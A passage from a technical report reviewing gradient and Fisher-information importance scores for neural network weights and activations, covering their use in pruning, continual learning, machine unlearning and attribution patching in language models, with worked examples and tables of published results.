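The difference is largest when a network fits its data perfectly. The toy network from the start of the report, with weights of 4 and 1 and inputs of 0.5 and 10, gave the correct answer, so the empirical Fisher score is zero for both weights. To compute the true score, we can treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, which is the assumption behind squared error. The score is then the square of each weight's input, or 0.25 and 100, so ½Fw² is 2 for the first weight and 50 for the second. Deleting either weight alone raises the loss by exactly its ½Fw².

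Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per example from the network's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true score, with no more computation than the empirical score requires. They think people still use the empirical version partly because deep-learning software makes it more convenient. Their objections concern its use as a measure of curvature in training, and they accept that methods based on it often work.

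van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested the difference in elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones. The method adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σ F(w − w_old)² to the loss, which discourages changes to weights with high Fisher scores. The strength λ is a setting that the user chooses. In one test, a network learned to classify ten kinds of small photographs in five tasks of two classes each:

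| How the Fisher score was computed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| True, averaging over all labels | 84.9% |
| True, on only 500 examples | 84.6% |
| True, one sampled label per example | 83.8% |
| Empirical | 83.3% |
| Empirical, squaring the summed gradient of each batch | 83.4% |
| No penalty | 69.5% |

The last version of the empirical score combines gradients before squaring them, so gradients of +3 and −3 in the same batch contribute 0 instead of 18. Van de Ven suspects that this version is the most common in the field, because PyTorch normally returns only one combined gradient per batch. Using any version was far better than using none. The exact computation did best, but it beat the empirical version by 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7 on each figure. On an easier task with handwritten digits, nearly all the versions reached the same accuracy, but the best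 value of λ differed between them by orders of magnitude. A value of λ copied from another paper could therefore fail if that paper computed the score differently.

Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) used this average in place of the empirical Fisher score. It is an even rougher estimate, because it includes gradients from thousands of earlier steps, when the weights were different, and combines the examples in a batch before squaring. Still, it performed about as well in five applications, such as merging several models into one. These tests measured the final performance of a procedure, so two scores could do equally well and still differ on individual weights.

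### Pruning by Fisher score

The two-weight example suggests that a Fisher score alone should be a poor guide to pruning, because it leaves out the size of the weight. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, tested this directly. They treat pruning as a journey from the weight's trained value to zero, and measure its length by how much the network's predictions change along the way. If the Fisher score stays constant on the journey and the other weights stay fixed, the length is

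√F × |w|

They present this criterion as a combination of two standard ones, magnitude and the Fisher score. Squaring it and dividing by 2 gives ½Fw², so it ranks weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage (1989) would if the Fisher score replaced the curvature. Their derivation is new, but the ranking is close to Optimal Brain Damage's. Their Fisher baseline omits the weight, which Optimal Brain Damage includes.

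The experiments used a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images), each trained on MNIST digits and on small color photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks had between 55,000 and 546,000 weights. The researchers removed weights in steps of 10% without retraining, and repeated everything with five random seeds. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over the whole range from 0% to 100% pruned:

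| Network and data | Magnitude | Fisher alone | √F × \|w\|, computed once | √F × \|w\|, recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.865 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.751 | 0.791 |

The Fisher score alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four settings and no better in the other. With half the weights removed, the transformer kept 29% of its original accuracy on photographs when pruned by Fisher score, and more than 94% when pruned by any version of the combined score. The combined score beat magnitude in all four settings when the researchers recomputed it at each step, but did worse than magnitude on the easiest task when they computed it only once.

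Berman and colleagues also recomputed the Fisher score at points along each weight's path to zero, which should give a more accurate length. For the small transformers, this took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the simple product and did not measurably improve the pruning.

Similarly, Tu, Berisha and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing the Model Order of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, found that a digit classifier quickly lost accuracy when they pruned by Fisher score alone. When they made 95% of the deletions by magnitude and the rest by Fisher score, they could remove about 96% of the weights in the fully connected layers before accuracy clearly dropped, compared with 93% for magnitude alone. They thought Fisher score alone failed because very small values are hard to estimate, which may add to the problem that the score ignores the weight's size.

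In some large language models, however, a Fisher score without the weight works well. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few. It scored each hidden unit inside the experts by summing the squared gradients of all the weights attached to it. Using 128 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, it ranked the 1.35 million units of the model Qwen1.5-MoE and switched off the top 12. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, and average accuracy on programming tasks fell from 28.6% to 10.7%. Average accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

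Low scores were also informative. Removing about 4% of the units, each with low scores on all eight tasks, lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 31.2%. The empirical Fisher score also worked better than magnitude when the researchers removed half of the experts.

The results may differ from those in the small networks because this score covers a whole unit. The gradient of a weight entering the unit depends on the size of the weights leaving it, and the gradient of a weight leaving it depends on how active the unit is. Summing the squared gradients therefore recovers some of the information about size that a single weight's Fisher score lacks.

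The 12 units may not be specific to mathematics. They had unusually large activations, and switching them off reduced the middle layers' attention to the first token by about 70%. He and colleagues explain that language models rely on this attention to stay stable while writing long answers, whereas a multiple-choice question takes only one token to answer.

### Weight-adjusted gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, return to the plain product of weight and gradient. Their score is −gw, the first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. They show that, apart from the sign, it is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. If u = log|w|, then w changes with u at a rate of w, and the chain rule gives

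∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂w) × (∂w/∂u) = g × w

A small step in u is a percentage change in w, so the score measures how sensitive the loss is to changing a weight by, say, 1%, whereas the plain gradient measures sensitivity to adding a fixed amount. A 1% increase adds 0.005 to a weight of 0.5 and 0.05 to a weight of 5.

This doesn't prove that the score predicts the effect of removing a weight, because removal sets the weight to zero, which is infinitely far away on a logarithmic scale and so not a small step. Only experiments can show whether the score finds the weights that a model cannot lose.

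The researchers fine-tuned three language models on programming, mathematics and common-sense tasks, ranked all the weights in their attention and feed-forward layers, and set a tiny number of them to zero. Zeroing about 1,500 weights was enough to bring the accuracy of LLaMA3.2-3B, which has roughly three billion weights, close to zero on most of the tasks. With 8,000 weights set to zero, Qwen3-4B answered a question about a boy named Greg by repeating his name endlessly.

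For comparison, Datta and colleagues zeroed the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by weight alone, taking the lowest, the highest or the largest absolute values. None of these six choices caused such consistent damage, and Qwen3-4B could still answer the question about Greg after each one. The number of weights deleted, extreme weight values and extreme gradients therefore do not explain the collapse on their own, and the product of weight and gradient carries information that neither carries alone.

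The study did not zero weights chosen by Fisher score or by ½Fw², so it cannot show that the signed product finds critical weights better than other gradient-based scores. It also did not zero random weights from the same layers. Because most of the selected weights were in the last layers, that test would show how much of the damage comes from their location.

The first-order estimate can also get the direction of the effect wrong. A high score predicts that removing a weight will raise the loss, and a strongly negative score predicts that removing it will lower the loss. Yet removing the lowest-scoring weights made the models collapse, just as removing the highest-scoring ones did.

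The neglected curvature could explain this. Suppose weight A from the earlier example is at 0.51 instead of 0.5, slightly past its minimum. Its gradient is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the first-order estimate is that removing it will lower the loss by about 0.02, but the loss actually rises by about 0.5. Reducing the weight slightly would lower the loss, but setting it to zero takes it far past the minimum. In a language model, interactions among the thousands of deleted weights could add to the error. The size of the score may therefore help to find critical weights even when its sign is wrong.

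A further experiment did include random selection and a curvature-based score, Optimal Brain Surgeon. The researchers compressed two models by storing most weights with 4 bits each, and used each method to choose the 5% or 10% of weight groups to keep at higher precision. For LLaMA3.2-3B, average accuracy on programming tasks was 29.2% with random groups, 29.7% with magnitude, 34.8% with Optimal Brain Surgeon and 35.2% with the absolute value of weight times gradient. The 0.4-point difference between the last two is smaller than the standard errors. For Gemma3-12B, all four methods were within about one percentage point of each other.

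## How the weights that matter for one dataset are found

A weight's importance score depends on the data, so researchers can look for the weights that matter for one kind of data, such as photographs of rockets or one person's private records. They may want to protect those weights, repair them, or erase what the network learned with them.

Much of the recent work is on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. One reason to do this is that someone has used a legal right to demand that the examples be deleted. Retraining from scratch without those examples would work, but it takes too much computation for a large network.

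### The procedure

Most methods follow these steps, though some leave one or two out:

1. Choose the target data, whose weights are sought, and reference data that represent everything else the network does.
2. Choose a loss, usually the one from training.
3. Score every weight on the target data and again on the reference data. Take absolute values or squares before averaging over examples, so that opposite gradients do not cancel.
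4. Contrast the two scores, for example by subtracting or dividing them.
5. Select the weights whose contrast exceeds a threshold, or a fixed share of weights with the highest contrasts.
6. Intervene by zeroing, shrinking, freezing or retraining the selected weights.
7. Measure the effect on target and reference examples that played no part in the earlier steps, and repeat the intervention on an equal number of random weights.

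The last step in unlearning requires comparison with a retrained network, because the right accuracy on the forgotten data is often not zero. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, trained a network on a set of small photographs with 5,000 images left out. It still classified 86.3% of the omitted images correctly, about the same as for test images. A network that has properly forgotten those images should therefore score about 86% on them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, warn that a much lower score can reveal what the network was made to forget. A network that recognizes other aircraft but labels a Boeing a mushroom has learned a wrong answer rather than forgotten the Boeing images.

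### Why target scores alone mislead

Many of the weights that score highest on the target data score highly on almost any data. A filter that detects edges helps a network recognize rockets, but also mushrooms and faces. Foster and colleagues consider the simplest rule, setting to zero every weight whose Fisher score on the target data is above zero. The network would forget the target data, but also nearly everything else it had learned, because most weights probably have some effect on the target.

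The same problem occurs in language models. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), who found that attribution methods select largely the same neurons for different memorized passages. The 12 units that He and colleagues found using mathematics problems also mattered for programming.

Reference scores can reveal this overlap, but the result depends on the contrast. Suppose three weights have these scores:

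| Weight | Target score | Reference score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 20 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 |

The target score ranks A first, although A matters almost as much for the reference data. The difference ranks B first. The ratio ranks C first, because C is the most specific to the target, but its scores are so small that removing it would probably change nothing.

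Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues tested both contrasts and a third, which multiplies the target score by a constant before subtracting. With a constant of 3, A scores 21 and B scores 5.9, so a large constant restores the ranking given by the target score alone. Their basic score is the absolute value of weight times gradient. They averaged the highest scores within each neuron and selected neurons until they had 30% of the network's weights. They then reset those weights to random values and retrained only them on the remaining data.

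The test for side effects paired each forgotten image with the most similar remaining image of the same class, measured by the network's internal representations. Damage to the resulting 4,575 images could be severe without much changing the average over all 35,000 remaining images. Selecting weights using reference scores, rather than target scores alone, consistently reduced this damage across eleven settings.

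### Filters behind a single mistake

Levin and colleagues took the target data to be a single misclassified image and the reference data to be the whole validation set. They wanted to find the filters responsible for the mistake. For each image, they computed the absolute gradient of the loss for every weight and averaged it over the weights of each filter k, which gives a score sₖ. They then standardized the score:

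ŝₖ = (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's score over the validation images, which the network had not seen in training. Suppose one filter averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If they score 0.5 and 0.03 on the image in question, their standardized scores are 1 and 4. The second filter ranks higher because its gradient, though much smaller, is more unusual for that filter.

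For each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, the researchers removed filters from ResNet-50 by setting their weights and the biases of the batch normalization that follows to zero. Removing the 100 most salient filters cut the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Removing the 100 least salient filters did not change that confidence.

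Lower confidence in the wrong class is weak evidence, since damaging a network can make it less confident in any answer. It is stronger evidence that removing about 30 of the most salient filters corrected the network's answers for 12% of the images, more than removing random filters did. Confidence in the right class rose most when about 20 filters were removed. Removing many more made the results worse, probably because some of the filters are also needed to recognize the object.

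In a second experiment, the researchers changed the filters slightly instead of removing them. For each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, they trained the network on that image alone for a single step. Updating only the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network.

Part of this success follows from the definition of a gradient. For a short step of fixed length, the loss falls by roughly the step's length times the size of the gradient over the weights being adjusted, so the filters with large gradients on an image will tend to be the best to adjust for that image.

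The effect on other images is a better test. For each training image, Levin and colleagues searched ImageNet-v2, a separately collected set, for the ten misclassified images with the most similar saliency profiles. Training the salient filters on the first image corrected more of these ten images than training random or least salient filters did. The similar images usually involved the same two classes. In one group, the network confused beagles with basset hounds in photographs taken from above or without the legs in view, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds.

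The method can also trace a mistake back to the pixels. Levin and colleagues computed which pixels would most increase the saliency of the ten highest-scoring filters. They applied this to a photograph of a great white shark that the network had labeled a killer whale, and the resulting map highlighted a seal and a boat. They then masked these parts of the image:

| Image | Killer whale | Great white shark |
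|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 4% |
| Seal masked | 53% | 12% |
| Seal and boat masked | 24% | 44% |

Pasting the highlighted region into 40 other shark photographs raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, though only by 3.75% on average. Levin and colleagues suggest that the network associates killer whales with a combination of sea animals and man-made structures, which often appears in ImageNet's killer whale pictures.

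### Protecting an earlier task

Elastic weight consolidation, which Foster and colleagues trace to Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), uses importance scores to limit changes to weights that mattered for an earlier task. Its penalty from the previous section, (λ/2) Σ F(w − w_old)², restrains each weight in proportion to its Fisher score F on that task, so it needs no threshold.

Suppose the old task left a weight at 0 and the new task's loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. With λ = 1, the loss plus the penalty is ½(w − 1)² + ½Fw², which is lowest at w = 1/(1 + F). If F is 9, the weight moves 10% of the way to 1, but if F is 0.1, it moves 91% of the way.

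The method does not need reference data, because a weight that matters for everything also matters for the old task and should be protected too. Comparing against reference data is necessary only when the aim is to change the target behavior without changing other behavior.

The large gain in van de Ven's experiments was relative to using no penalty, so part of it may come from keeping the weights close to their old values. A comparison with a penalty of the same strength for every weight would separate that effect from the benefit of penalizing changes to important weights more.

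### Shrinking weights to forget data

Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method of Foster and colleagues, shrinks weights that are much more important for the data to be forgotten than for the training data as a whole. It computes a Fisher score on each, F_forget and F_all, and selects a weight if

F_forget > α × F_all

It then multiplies each selected weight by λ × F_all / F_forget, capped at 1. The user sets α and λ. The network needs no further training, and F_all only has to be computed once, so the user can store it and discard the training data.

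Foster and colleagues introduced the gradual shrinking because they thought that setting weights to zero would treat borderline cases too harshly. But the settings they used for small photographs and for face recognition make the method close to ordinary pruning. For small photographs, they usually set α = 10 and λ = 1. A selected weight then has a ratio F_forget / F_all above 10, so it keeps less than a tenth of its value. For face recognition, they set α = 50 and λ = 0.1, so a selected weight keeps less than 0.2% of its value.

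The threshold also becomes stricter as the share of data to be forgotten grows, because F_all includes those data. Foster and colleagues justify including them by assuming that they are a tiny part of the whole. If the scores are averages over examples and the forgotten data make up 1% of the dataset, a weight must score 11 times as high on them as on the remaining data to pass the threshold of 10. At 5%, it must score 19 times as high. At 10%, no weight can pass, because F_forget / F_all cannot exceed 10 even if the weight scores zero on everything else. Foster and colleagues list forgetting large parts of a dataset as an open problem.

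In one test, Foster and colleagues removed the class "rocket" from a ResNet-18 that recognized 100 kinds of objects. They also tried a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training data:

| | Original network | Retrained without rockets | Selective Synaptic Dampening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other classes | 76.3% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
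| Accuracy on rockets | 80.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Rockets the attack identified as training data | 93.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The method changed 1.7% of the weights and took about two minutes, while retraining took half an hour. An older method, Fisher Forgetting, adds noise to all the weights according to their relative importance, and it reduced accuracy on the other classes to 1.2%. This suggests that leaving most weights untouched is important. These results do not include the control in step 7, which here would mean shrinking a random 1.7% of the weights.

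The method did less well when the forgotten images resembled the rest. In another test, a ResNet-18 sorted images into 20 broad classes, and the researchers tried to make it forget the pictures of the sea in one class. A network retrained without those pictures still classified 91% of them correctly, compared with 75% for the network treated with Selective Synaptic Dampening. The method had removed knowledge that the network could have learned from other images.

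### Updating only the salient weights

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, used a simpler rule. They computed the gradient of the loss on the data to be forgotten and allowed a weight to change only if

|g| ≥ γ

The threshold γ is usually the median, so half of the weights can change. Training then adjusts these weights so that the model gives random wrong labels to the images it is meant to forget, while a second term in the loss preserves the right answers on the remaining images.

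The plain gradient suits this purpose better than it suits pruning, because training changes the weights in small steps rather than setting them to zero. But the selection uses no reference data, so the chosen half probably includes many weights that matter for all the images. The second term in the loss has to preserve what those weights do for the other images.

Fan and colleagues also added the mask to existing unlearning methods. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 had to forget a random 10% of its training images. The table gives the average difference from a retrained network, in percentage points, over three measures of accuracy and a membership inference attack:

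| Unlearning method | All weights can change | Only salient weights can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 7.15 | 1.15 |
| Training on the remaining data | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| Estimating the influence of each example | 4.06 | 3.57 |
| Raising the loss on the forgotten data | 4.12 | 4.06 |

The mask helped every method, but by very different amounts. Most of the large gain for random labels came from the attack, where the difference from the retrained network fell from 24.5 points to 1.5. The table doesn't show whether the choice of weights mattered, because letting a random half of the weights change might have helped as well.

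Fan and colleagues compared random and gradient masks for image generation. They made a generator forget the class "airplane" and displayed sample pictures. With a random mask, requests for airplanes sometimes produced noise, and pictures of some other classes became worse. The gradient mask produced better pictures. This is direct evidence that selecting weights by gradient helped, though it consists of a few pictures judged by eye.

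The result also depended on how many weights could change. With only 10%, the generator failed to forget airplanes, and with 90% it forgot them but produced worse pictures of other things.

### Variations for other kinds of networks

*Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapts these rules to families of models that developers derive from one another. The method computes Fisher scores for the data to be forgotten on the original model, then reuses them to select weights in its descendants, so that the data's influence can be removed from all the models at the same time. When a single class was removed, accuracy on it fell to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes averaged 94.5%. The approach assumes that a weight keeps much the same role after further training.

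In personalized federated learning, many participants train shared layers together without exchanging their data, and each keeps some layers private. In *pFedUL*, Liu, Li and Zhang (2026) remove a participant by discarding its private layers and correcting the shared ones. They use Fisher scores to estimate how much that participant's data affected each layer, and report forgetting comparable to that of full retraining.

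Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Multimodal Graph Unlearning via Feature-Dimension Aware Quantile Selection*, found a problem with selecting the same share of weights from every layer. They studied neural networks that process graphs, such as social networks, in which each node has a long list of numbers describing its text and images. The first layer takes the whole list as input, so it can contain most of the network's weights. For example, if the list has 2,000 numbers and each later layer works with 200, the first layer has 400,000 weights and a later one has 40,000. Selecting 10% of the weights in each layer then changes 40,000 weights in the first layer but only 4,000 in a later one.

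They argue that such heavy editing of the first layer destroys what the network has learned about text and images, so they select a smaller share of that layer's weights. They keep the same scores and change only the thresholds, so part of the damage caused by earlier methods may have come from the selection rule rather than the scores.

Most of the experiments above used image classifiers. *SIMU* (2025) points out that tests of these methods on text mostly used models like BERT, which fill in missing words. Little was therefore known about how well the methods would transfer to models that write text.

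### Whether the selected weights hold the knowledge

If changing the selected weights removes a behavior, the behavior depended on them in some way. If changing randomly chosen weights has less effect, the scores helped identify which weights to change. Neither result shows that the network stored the knowledge behind the behavior in the selected weights, because changing other weights might work equally well.

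Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on two language models, LLaMA3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. The models had to forget 10% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The study concentrated on the feed-forward layers of the transformer, where earlier research had placed factual knowledge. The output of such a layer is a sum of learned vectors,

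m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where the text determines the numbers m and training determines the vectors v.

Lee and colleagues ranked the vectors with three published localization methods and applied the same unlearning procedure to the top 10% in each ranking. For comparison, they also applied it to a random 10%. A model loses other knowledge as it forgets, so they measured the trade-off over the whole process. The table gives the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, where higher is better:

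| Vectors updated | LLaMA3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Chosen by activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best on both models, and MemFlex, which uses gradients, did worst. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to rank vectors, since the original versions select other parts of the network, so the comparison may understate how well those methods work.

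The methods might also have failed because they picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, the researchers first trained each model on the 90% of questions it was meant to keep. They then trained it on the other 10% while allowing only a random tenth of the vectors to change, so they knew where the new knowledge was stored. Finally, they tried to remove that knowledge by updating either those vectors or a different random tenth.

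Knowing the right location made no detectable difference. Across four unlearning procedures and two models, the average gap between the two choices ranged from 0.004 to 0.018 on the same measure, and no p-value was below 0.3. With five runs per comparison, a small advantage is still possible, but a large one is unlikely. Hase and colleagues had raised similar doubts in 2023 about whether locating a fact helps researchers edit it.

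The formula for the layer suggests why changing other vectors can also remove the answer. Suppose each vector is a single number and a question gives m₁ = m₂ = 1. Training on the answer has moved v₁ from 0 to 3, while v₂ is still 0, so the layer outputs 3. Setting v₁ back to 0 removes the answer, but so does setting v₂ to −3, because v₂ then cancels v₁. Changing v₂ could disturb the answers to other questions that use it, but in a large model the change can be spread across many vectors.

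A model can stop giving an answer while still storing it. With one of the two solutions, the layer outputs 3 again if later training moves v₂ back to 0, even though it hasn't been taught the answer again. With the other, v₁ is 0, so restoring v₂ does not bring the answer back.

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten knowledge would return. They trained language models with about 1 and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only a separate, randomly chosen 5% of the weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

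The researchers gave each weight a score based on how much, and in which direction, unlearning had changed it. They then measured how well an unlearning method found the right weights by the probability that a weight from the planted set would score higher than one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods reached 0.515. A simple method told the right weights reached 0.915.

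This test puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage, because the planted weights were scattered at random. Every large component contains about the same share of them, so no large component is a better choice than another. The researchers also measured precision within the components that such methods had selected, but the results were no better. Ordinary training might store knowledge less randomly, which could make it easier to find.

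The researchers tried to recover the forgotten details by training the models on other people's details and then asking about each forgotten person 200 times. The method that targeted the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone and driver's license numbers, it did no better than SimNPO, the best existing method, which had changed weights almost indiscriminately. The two methods also use different training objectives, so which weights were changed may not fully explain the difference for email addresses. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same and varied only the location of the changes, but they measured the models immediately after unlearning.

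*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2025) also supports localization. Guo et al. changed only the feed-forward layers that look up facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Compared with other choices of what to change, this made the unlearning harder to reverse and more robust to different ways of asking, with fewer side effects.

However, the researchers made the successful selection without gradient scores. For the sports facts, they chose the layers by hand, based on earlier studies of how models recall facts and on classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the model's activations. They compared this approach with other methods, including attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* suggests that methods of this kind can favor components that merely pass a fact on to the output. Changing those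 components may leave the fact in the model and accessible by another route.

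## Gradient scores for neurons, attention heads and connections in language models

Attribution patching, one of the methods that *Mechanistic Unlearning* tested, uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, a slower procedure. Both score a model's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular prompt, rather than its weights.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ only in a detail that changes the answer. In one pair from *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the model has to name the country a city is in, and the city is Barcelona in the first prompt and Beijing in the second. Researchers run the model on both prompts and store the activations. They then run the first prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, with its value from the second prompt. The model recomputes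 everything after that point, and the researchers measure how much the probability of the answer "Spain" falls.

The replacement is a value that the component takes on another prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) notes that several researchers prefer this to setting activations to a constant or adding noise. The combination of activations can still be unusual, because all the others come from the first prompt.

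The result also depends on the second prompt. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues point out that if the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model chooses the right person over a random name, not simply how it produces the right name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two ways of changing the input: swapping a word and adding random noise. In a test of factual recall, noise produced a clear peak in the effects of the feed-forward layers around layer 16, but word swaps did not. The two methods also identified different attention heads in the test with names. Activation patching therefore measures the exact effect of one particular intervention, and that effect is the standard for judging the gradient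 estimates.

Patching requires a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and L is the output being measured, then

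effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

When the activation is a vector, the score is the sum of the products for its entries. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass through the first run gives every gradient, so the method needs three passes instead of 2.7 billion.

The same passes can score the connections between components. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so patching one connection changes one term of that sum. The score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. Even GPT-2 small, with about 120 million weights, has 32,491 such connections (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

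Researchers can patch the components with the highest estimates to find any that scored too high. Important components that scored too low are harder to find, because researchers don't patch the low-scoring ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for what makes scores too low, and found two causes.

### Saturated attention and canceling effects

An attention head scores each position by comparing a vector called a query with that position's vector, called a key. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one position gets almost all the attention, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, so the gradient through the softmax is close to zero.

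Suppose a key's score is 8 relative to the alternatives, which gives it an attention weight of 0.9997. If patching lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The weight's slope at a score of 8 is 0.00034, so the linear estimate of the change is −10 × 0.00034 = −0.0034, which is more than 250 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues fixed this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, they would multiply the attention weight's true change of −0.88 by the gradient with respect to that weight. For all queries and keys together, this fix takes less computation than two forward passes.

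The second problem occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If an estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, two of the three worst cases among the neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

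GradDrop corrects for this cancellation by running one extra backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single layer, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, so the average is no longer close to zero. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

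AtP\* combines both fixes. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, plain attribution patching needed less computation than the other approximations tested to find the most important components, and AtP\* improved on it. But Kramár and colleagues compared only rankings, so they did not test whether the estimated effects were the right size.

### Integrated gradients and curvature

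Another remedy for flat regions is to average the gradient over several points, as Integrated Gradients does between a baseline and an image. Hanna and colleagues did this for connections, using five blends of the two prompts' embeddings. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) did it for single components, using ten values between zero and the component's activation.

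On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the averaged scores for connections had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of actual patching, always higher than the correlation for scores from a single gradient. But the averaged scores did not consistently have a smaller total error, and they ranked the full set of connections less accurately, although they were better at identifying the top 50 or so.

That often sufficed to find better circuits. To test a circuit, the researchers patched every connection outside it and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For matching verbs to their subjects, circuits chosen with the single gradient were useless if they had fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked the connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer, which the averaged gradient found. But on the task with names, both kinds of circuit leveled off at about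 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by actual patching quickly passed 80%.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, corrected the estimate with the next term of the Taylor expansion. If the activation changes by δ, the effect is approximately

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. One additional backward pass computes the second term, which accounts for curvature, without building the whole matrix. For large changes, the method can divide the path into steps and correct each one.

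The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse.

The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

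| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too slow |

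The five-step correction nearly eliminated the error for names on two of the models, but errors of 40% or more remained for facts. On Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Integrated Gradients did about as well as the five-step correction, but on Llama-3.1-8B it would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task. The comparison did not include AtP\*.

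Another approach is to measure the effects of some components exactly by patching them, then use the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. If the estimates in a sample are too low by a median of 0.02, one can add 0.02 to all the unmeasured estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this correction made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same time to patch the highest-scoring neurons.

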